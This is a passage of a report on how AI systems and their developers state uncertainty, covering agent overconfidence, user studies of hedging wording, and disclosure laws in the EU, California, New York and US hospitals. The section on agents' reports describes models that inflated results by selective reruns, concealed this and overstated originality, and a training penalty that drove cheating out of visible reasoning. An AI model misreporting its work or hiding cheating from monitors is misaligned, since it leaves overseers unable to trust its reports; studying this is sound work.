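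If an operator knew that agents reporting 77% confidence usually succeed about 31% of the time, lowering every figure could correct the average. It would not help the operator decide which tasks to stop, because the tasks would stay in the same order. *Last Step Matters* found that early confidence only weakly predicted which tasks would fail. A manager supervising 100 such agents could know that about 69 will fail but not learn which ones until their tasks were nearly finished.

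### Reports on an agent's own work

An agent's final report may overstate its results even when the agent has enough information to describe them accurately. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, try to invent a new method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

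Both models suggested in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If the scores of ten such runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements, while Sol's did not mention them. Both models also overstated how original their methods were.

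The models could have avoided misleading readers about the scores by adding one sentence, "This is the best of several nearly identical runs." According to the records, both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their results, so the problem looks more like a failure of what Murphy called consistency, or saying what one believes, than simply a lack of knowledge. Owen and Bye are more cautious, and say it is unclear how much the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

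Newer models did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had probably memorised the human method, and its write-up did not mention that it had built on existing work. This was one task with a handful of models, so it can't show how often agents exaggerate. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a related weakness when agents spent six days on two unpublished research questions. The agents were poor judges of what was publishable, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

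Penalising a model for admitting to cheating in its written reasoning can hide the cheating. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run with such a penalty. Cheating-related terms fell by 61%, but signs of cheating rose by 26% and the share that went unmentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### What users think a model knows

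Even if a model's internal confidence is informative, users may not be able to infer it from the text. Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with an AI model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's scores for telling right answers from wrong ones averaged about 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

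Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer who wants appropriate trust in a model therefore has a reason to keep explanations short, or at least not to lengthen them just to reassure users.

People gave the lowest ratings when an explanation began "I am not sure", higher ratings when it began "I am somewhat sure", and the highest when it began "I am sure". The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched. People's calibration and discrimination both improved.

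For multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, and the matched wording did not make these choices more accurate. They had no outside help, and most lacked expert knowledge of the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a choice only if the user has a better alternative, such as looking up the answer, asking an expert or putting off the decision.

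Exact wording can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

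All the published figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance. But the gap between 4% and 52% is far too large to be chance. A model that writes "I'm not sure" about answers with a 70% chance of being right could lead people to discard many correct ones. The neutral phrase "I would answer" also led most people to rely on the answer, so people infer some confidence even when a model states none.

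### Hedges when people can check

In a September 2023 experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any other sources they liked, as people often can outside the laboratory. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for only four of the questions. For some participants, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but it seems...").

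| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with a general hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy compared with unhedged answers. General hedges ("It's unclear") had effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. The two kinds did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment does not show that first-person hedges work better.

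The researchers placed the hedges at random, so participants could not use them to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. They apparently did better because they relied less on a system that was wrong half the time, but they still did no better than people with no AI. If the system had been right 95% of the time, random hedges might have made people's answers worse.

Participants also reported checking more when they saw a hedge. In the first-person group, they said they had searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. This is the most encouraging result for stated uncertainty, because searching, unlike lowering one's confidence, can correct a wrong answer. The extra checking would prevent more errors if the hedges appeared mainly on wrong answers.

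Users may still prefer hedges that tell them little. In another experiment, 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, regardless of how accurate the advice was. A company that adjusted its model to please such users might add a mild hedge to every answer, and users then couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers were less reliable.

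### Do people ignore constant disclaimers?

A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong. A user who follows the disclaimer's advice to check important information might have to check all 100 to find the errors, and most people will not do that. If the assistant hedged on only 15 answers, including seven of the wrong ones, the user could find those seven with 15 checks.

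People therefore have a good reason to ignore a constant disclaimer once they have read it, but it is harder to establish whether they do. Neither the medical experiment nor Steyvers and colleagues' experiments tested the same warning under every answer for weeks. The medical experiment had only eight questions and hedged half of the answers, and participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments saw 40 questions in one sitting. The closest evidence comes from other routine declarations, such as the Take 5 cards that construction workers completed without changing how they worked.

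A constant disclaimer could still help someone who has never used an AI system and doesn't know that it can invent facts. It may also keep people from treating every unhedged answer as safe, a mistake that selective hedges could cause. In the medical experiment, people who saw general hedges on half of the answers agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged ones, compared with 80.9% among people who saw no hedges. That small difference may be due to chance, and the first-person group showed no such increase.

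An operator could test a disclaimer cheaply by planting a few known errors in a practice version of the product. Some users would see the disclaimer on every answer, some would see hedges based on the model's measured confidence, and others would see neither. After a month, the operator could compare how many planted errors each group caught and how many correct answers it wasted time checking.

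## Legal duties to state uncertainty about AI

Several governments now require developers to disclose facts about their AI systems to the public, officials or customers. Few of these laws require anyone to state how often a system is wrong. The table lists the main laws as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What developers must state | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, limitations and conditions that could cause errors | Operators | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
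| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Capabilities and limitations; for the most powerful models, also risk assessments | Companies building on the model, and the EU's AI Office | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public and state officials | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public and state officials | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
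| US health-software rule | Test results, limitations and other facts about predictive tools | Hospitals and clinics | Applied from January 2025; repeal proposed in December 2025 |

### Europe's instructions for operators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring useful declarations of uncertainty. It treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as helping to decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Developers must give operators instructions that state how accurate the system was in tests, which measure of accuracy they used, and which foreseeable conditions could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also report how well it works for particular groups of people. Operators must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system, so they have a reason to use the information.

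The Act does not require a margin of error. A developer whose system got 46 of 50 test cases right could report 92% accuracy, although the true figure could easily be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Technical standards could settle such details, but most do not exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

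The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. EU governments gave final approval to the delay in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules will apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only postpones the problem and leaves excessive demands on developers in place. Nobody can yet study whether developers comply with the instructions rule or whether operators benefit from it.

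The rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are already in force. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

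A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. In it, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its conclusion fails if the model can break into a well-defended network without help. The AI Office then knows what new evidence should change the decision. Critics found this information missing from Anthropic's account of biological risk.

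However, most operators will not see these reports. The code asks developers to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Meta declined to sign the code. European Parliament Research notes that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard would.

### California and New York

The American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are mainly about catastrophes. They apply to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's, as the law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

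The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the duties in full. When releasing a model, every covered developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set the thresholds for deciding that a model could be dangerous.

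None of these items is an error rate, a probability or a range. A developer could comply without revealing that its model invents one reference in ten. Legislators may have left such errors out deliberately, because they defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But even for catastrophic risks, a developer might report that it assessed the risk as "low" without saying what that means. The law also accepts a system card in place of a separate report, so companies that already publish long cards may have to change little.

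Some of the most sensitive information goes only to officials. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The bill published by the New York State Senate exempts these summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law. Secrecy may make developers more candid, which is the effect military strategists hoped for when they kept no written record of their premortems. But outsiders then have to trust officials to read the summaries and respond.

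New York will have few people to do this at first. Its new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027, but these state laws could be short-lived. A draft federal law would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

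### Predictive tools in hospitals

US hospitals use software to make predictions, such as which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include how the developer tested the tool, how well it performed, its known limitations and the uses to avoid. For some of these facts, such as the results of outside tests, the developer may state that no information is available. This is also useful, because the hospital then knows that nobody independent has checked the tool.

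*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) shows why such checks matter. The researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic's own documents reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for discrimination, meaning how well the tool tells patients with sepsis from the others. The researchers found a score of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

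Epic's figures may have been accurate for the hospitals and the definition of sepsis it used, but a hospital still needs to know where a figure comes from and whether it holds for its own patients. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that only 61% of the hospitals using such models had evaluated their accuracy on local data.

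In December 2025 the US health department proposed abolishing the requirement as part of a wider cut in its software rules. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the 31 facts changed which tools hospitals chose or how they used them, so supporters and opponents of the repeal both lack good evidence about how the rule affects patients.

### Compliance when employers decide whether a law applies

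New York City has had a narrower disclosure law since 2023. Employers that use software to screen job applicants must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it is used. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found audit results from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

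The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An applicant can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no such software, considers its software exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Because of this ambiguity, an audit with bad results could look worse than no audit, which gives employers a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

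New York City did little to check whether companies complied with the law. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

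An applicant may learn little even from a published audit. Its main figure is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the software selects divided by the share for the most-selected group. If the software selects 40 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, below the 0.8 that US regulators often treat as a warning sign. But with so few applicants, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.49 to 1.15, so the data are consistent with both serious discrimination and none. The city doesn't require employers to publish this range, though a statistician could calculate it from the number of applicants, which they must publish. The law also doesn't require any evidence that the software selects people who are good at the job.

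To set an example, the UK government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. Each record covers how the tool works, what data it uses and its risks. *Use of AI in Government* (House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts, 2025) found only 33 records in January 2025. Because some tools were exempt, nobody outside government could tell how many records were missing. A complete list of the tools in use, even without further details, would let outsiders count the missing records.

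### What an operator can do with a number

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarises patients' records, and the instructions warn that "output may be inaccurate". The warning would be true whether the tool left an important fact out of one summary in 1,000 or one in three, so the hospital can't use it to decide whether doctors should check the summaries.

Now suppose the instructions say that in March 2026 two doctors compared 400 summaries of long records, written by version 2.1 of the tool, with the originals, and that 32 summaries omitted an important diagnosis, drug or allergy. The omission rate is 32/400 = 8%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 11%. If checking a summary costs 4 and an omission that nobody catches costs 80, the hospital should check whenever the chance of an omission exceeds

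4 / 80 = 5%

The expected loss from an unchecked summary is 0.08 × 80 = 6.4, so checking saves 2.4 on average. Checking still comes out slightly ahead at the bottom of the range, which is 5.3% before rounding.

This assumes that the doctor who checks a summary always notices the omission. If doctors catch only 80% of omissions, the threshold rises to 4 / (0.8 × 80) = 6.25%. Checking is still the better choice at 8%, but the threshold now falls inside the range, so the hospital can't be confident that checking is better. A larger test could narrow the range. If the developer found 128 omissions in 1,600 summaries, the rate would still be 8%, but the range would be 6.7% to 9.3%, entirely above the threshold.

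Separate figures for long and short records are more useful than a single average. Suppose a quarter of the hospital's summaries are of long records and the tool omits something important from only 1% of the short ones. Assuming again that doctors catch every omission, the costs per 1,000 summaries are as follows.

| Policy | Cost of checking | Cost of omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | 0 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
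| Check all | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Check only long records | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |

The average omission rate is 2.75%. Because this is below 5%, a hospital that knew only the average would check nothing, which would cost 600 more than the best policy.

The details about the test also let the hospital check the statement by comparing 100 of its own long summaries with the originals. If the true rate there were 8%, it would find 16 or more omissions less than 1% of the time, so finding that many would be a good reason to distrust the developer's figure. The hospital can tell from the date and version number when the figure may be out of date. Europe's instructions for high-risk systems could contain most of this information, but a developer could leave all of it out of the report that New York requires.

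### Who checks the statements

Regulators can demand documents and fine companies, but the maximum fines vary widely. California and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is up to $300 million.

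Suppose such a company could gain $20 million in sales from a false statement and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The expected fine would be at most $100,000 for a first violation in New York and at most $30 million in the EU. Only the EU maximum exceeds the gain. Damage to the company's reputation might still deter it in New York, but private citizens couldn't sue under the RAISE Act.

A penalty for false statements can also encourage vague ones if the law doesn't specify what developers must report. An official can disprove "32 omissions in 400 summaries" by recounting, but "the risk is low" is much harder to disprove. New York forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception protects honest developers who turn out to be wrong, which should make them more willing to give numbers.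 Still, a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague statement, as lawyers often do with company risk factors. Requiring a count, a sample size and a date would prevent developers from reporting only a vague statement.

Officials may also struggle to get information that a company wants to withhold. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 while investigating incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November. The complaint, as quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), alleges that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages describing "select security incidents". These are one side's allegations, and Johnson does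 not connect the suit to SB 53. But if the allegations are true, even a state with a subpoena could not quickly establish how many incidents had occurred.

Outside assessors who work within a company may learn more. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. It had more control over METR's contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card, which it could review and edit. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

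In November, OpenAI (2026) described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A short delay may give the company time to fix a security hole, but after several months operators could already have adopted the model by the time they learn about a problem. Leading developers now release new models every few weeks or months.

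Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators place inside large banks. But banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas both AI companies chose their assessors and entered these arrangements voluntarily. An assessor that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if nobody edits its reports.

An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects whether they report truthfully. Factories in Gujarat had to have outside auditors measure their pollution, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund,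 and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether an AI model might deceive its developer. But the trial showed that independence can improve both the reports and the behaviour they describe. An AI law could copy its main features by having developers pay into a fund and letting a regulator choose the assessors. New York already charges large developers for its oversight office's costs, so it has a way to collect the money.

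### The case for a duty

Developers know things about their products that operators would have to pay to discover. If 200 hospitals each checked 400 summaries at a cost of 4 per summary, they would spend 320,000, while the developer could run the same test once for 1,600. Hospitals would still need to check whether the result held for their own patients, but they could use smaller samples and would know which errors to look for.

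Chakraborti and colleagues found that developers on Hugging Face don't reliably provide this information voluntarily, even for medical and financial models. A duty that covers every competitor would keep developers who disclose it from losing customers to those who don't. If everyone used the same test, customers could also compare products.

Disclosure rules can also adapt more easily than rules about how to build a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to require developers to publish their own safety commitments, but a weaker reason to leave out error rates, since developers can count omissions again whenever the model changes.

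### The case against

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the European Commission an estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. In the hospital example, if the amounts are in euros, disclosing separate omission rates saves €0.60 per summary compared with checking nothing. The hospitals using the tool would together have to produce about 40,000 to 67,000 summaries to recover the compliance cost. A widely used product would reach this quickly, but one made for a few small clinics might never do so. This comparison overstates the cost of disclosure, because the estimate covers all the duties for a high-risk system, not just the instructions.

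Companies also worry about trade secrets and security. A detailed account of how a model fails could help competitors copy the tests or attackers exploit the weakness. New York allows redactions, but developers must describe and justify them where they can and keep the full text for five years. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided someone with access to the full text occasionally checks whether the redactions were necessary. The objection is stronger for cyberattacks and weapons than for ordinary errors, because a count of omitted allergies, for example, seldom reveals how a developer built its model.

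Disclosing an error rate could increase or reduce a developer's liability. A patient harmed by an omission might use the developer's 8% figure as evidence that it knowingly sold a faulty product. The developer might instead argue that it had warned the hospital, which should have checked the summary. If courts accepted that argument too readily, developers could publish a high error rate and leave operators to deal with the consequences. Legislators could reduce this danger by stating that disclosure doesn't excuse a developer from fixing faults it could reasonably fix.

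False reassurance is harder to prevent. A hospital may trust a product more just because it comes with official instructions, and developers can choose easy tests. If the 400 records had all come from one well-organised hospital, the 8% figure would be accurate but would still mislead other hospitals. The sepsis tool's documents gave specific figures, but these did not describe how the tool performed in Michigan. A standard test leaves developers less choice, but they may then train their models to do well on it.

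Experience with other compulsory labels should also make legislators cautious. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. Governments elsewhere copied the policy. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reanalysed the data and found that a salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised admissions before the grades began, and that the apparent benefit was admissions returning to normal.

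These objections are stronger against a general duty to describe every limitation than against a duty to report a few measured error rates for a defined use. The developer of a record-summarising tool can count the omissions in its summaries, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't measure every error its users might care about. If required to, the chatbot's developer would probably respond with a long list of warnings.

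### Which features have been tested

Researchers have tested only some of the features that such a law might include, and mostly on something other than AI documents.

| Feature | Best evidence | Tested with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities instead of plain forecasts or advice | Players made better decisions in road-salting experiments | Not in documents for operators |
| A range around a figure | Surveys found little loss of trust | No |
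| Specific wording | Investors and analysts responded more to specific company risk factors, but this is a correlation | No |
| Written documentation | Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems in a dataset earlier | Yes, in one small study |
| Warnings on particular answers | People reported checking hedged medical answers more often | Yes, but the hedges were random |
| Assessors whom the company doesn't choose or pay directly | Auditors of Indian factories reported more truthfully | No |
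| A decision threshold next to the estimate | Inferred from the cost-loss rule | No |
| The date and model version | Inferred from how quickly models change | No |
| Larger fines for false statements | Inferred from companies' incentives | No |

Some of the untested features are riskier than others. Adding a date and version number takes little effort and is hard to misuse. A printed threshold could mislead a hospital where errors have different consequences from those the developer assumed, so the developer would do better to give the error rate and the formula and let each operator enter its own values for those consequences. Large fines could make developers more accurate or more vague, depending on what the law requires them to report. Because Europe postponed its high-risk rules, regulators have a year to try different versions of the instructions with operators before the first deadline.
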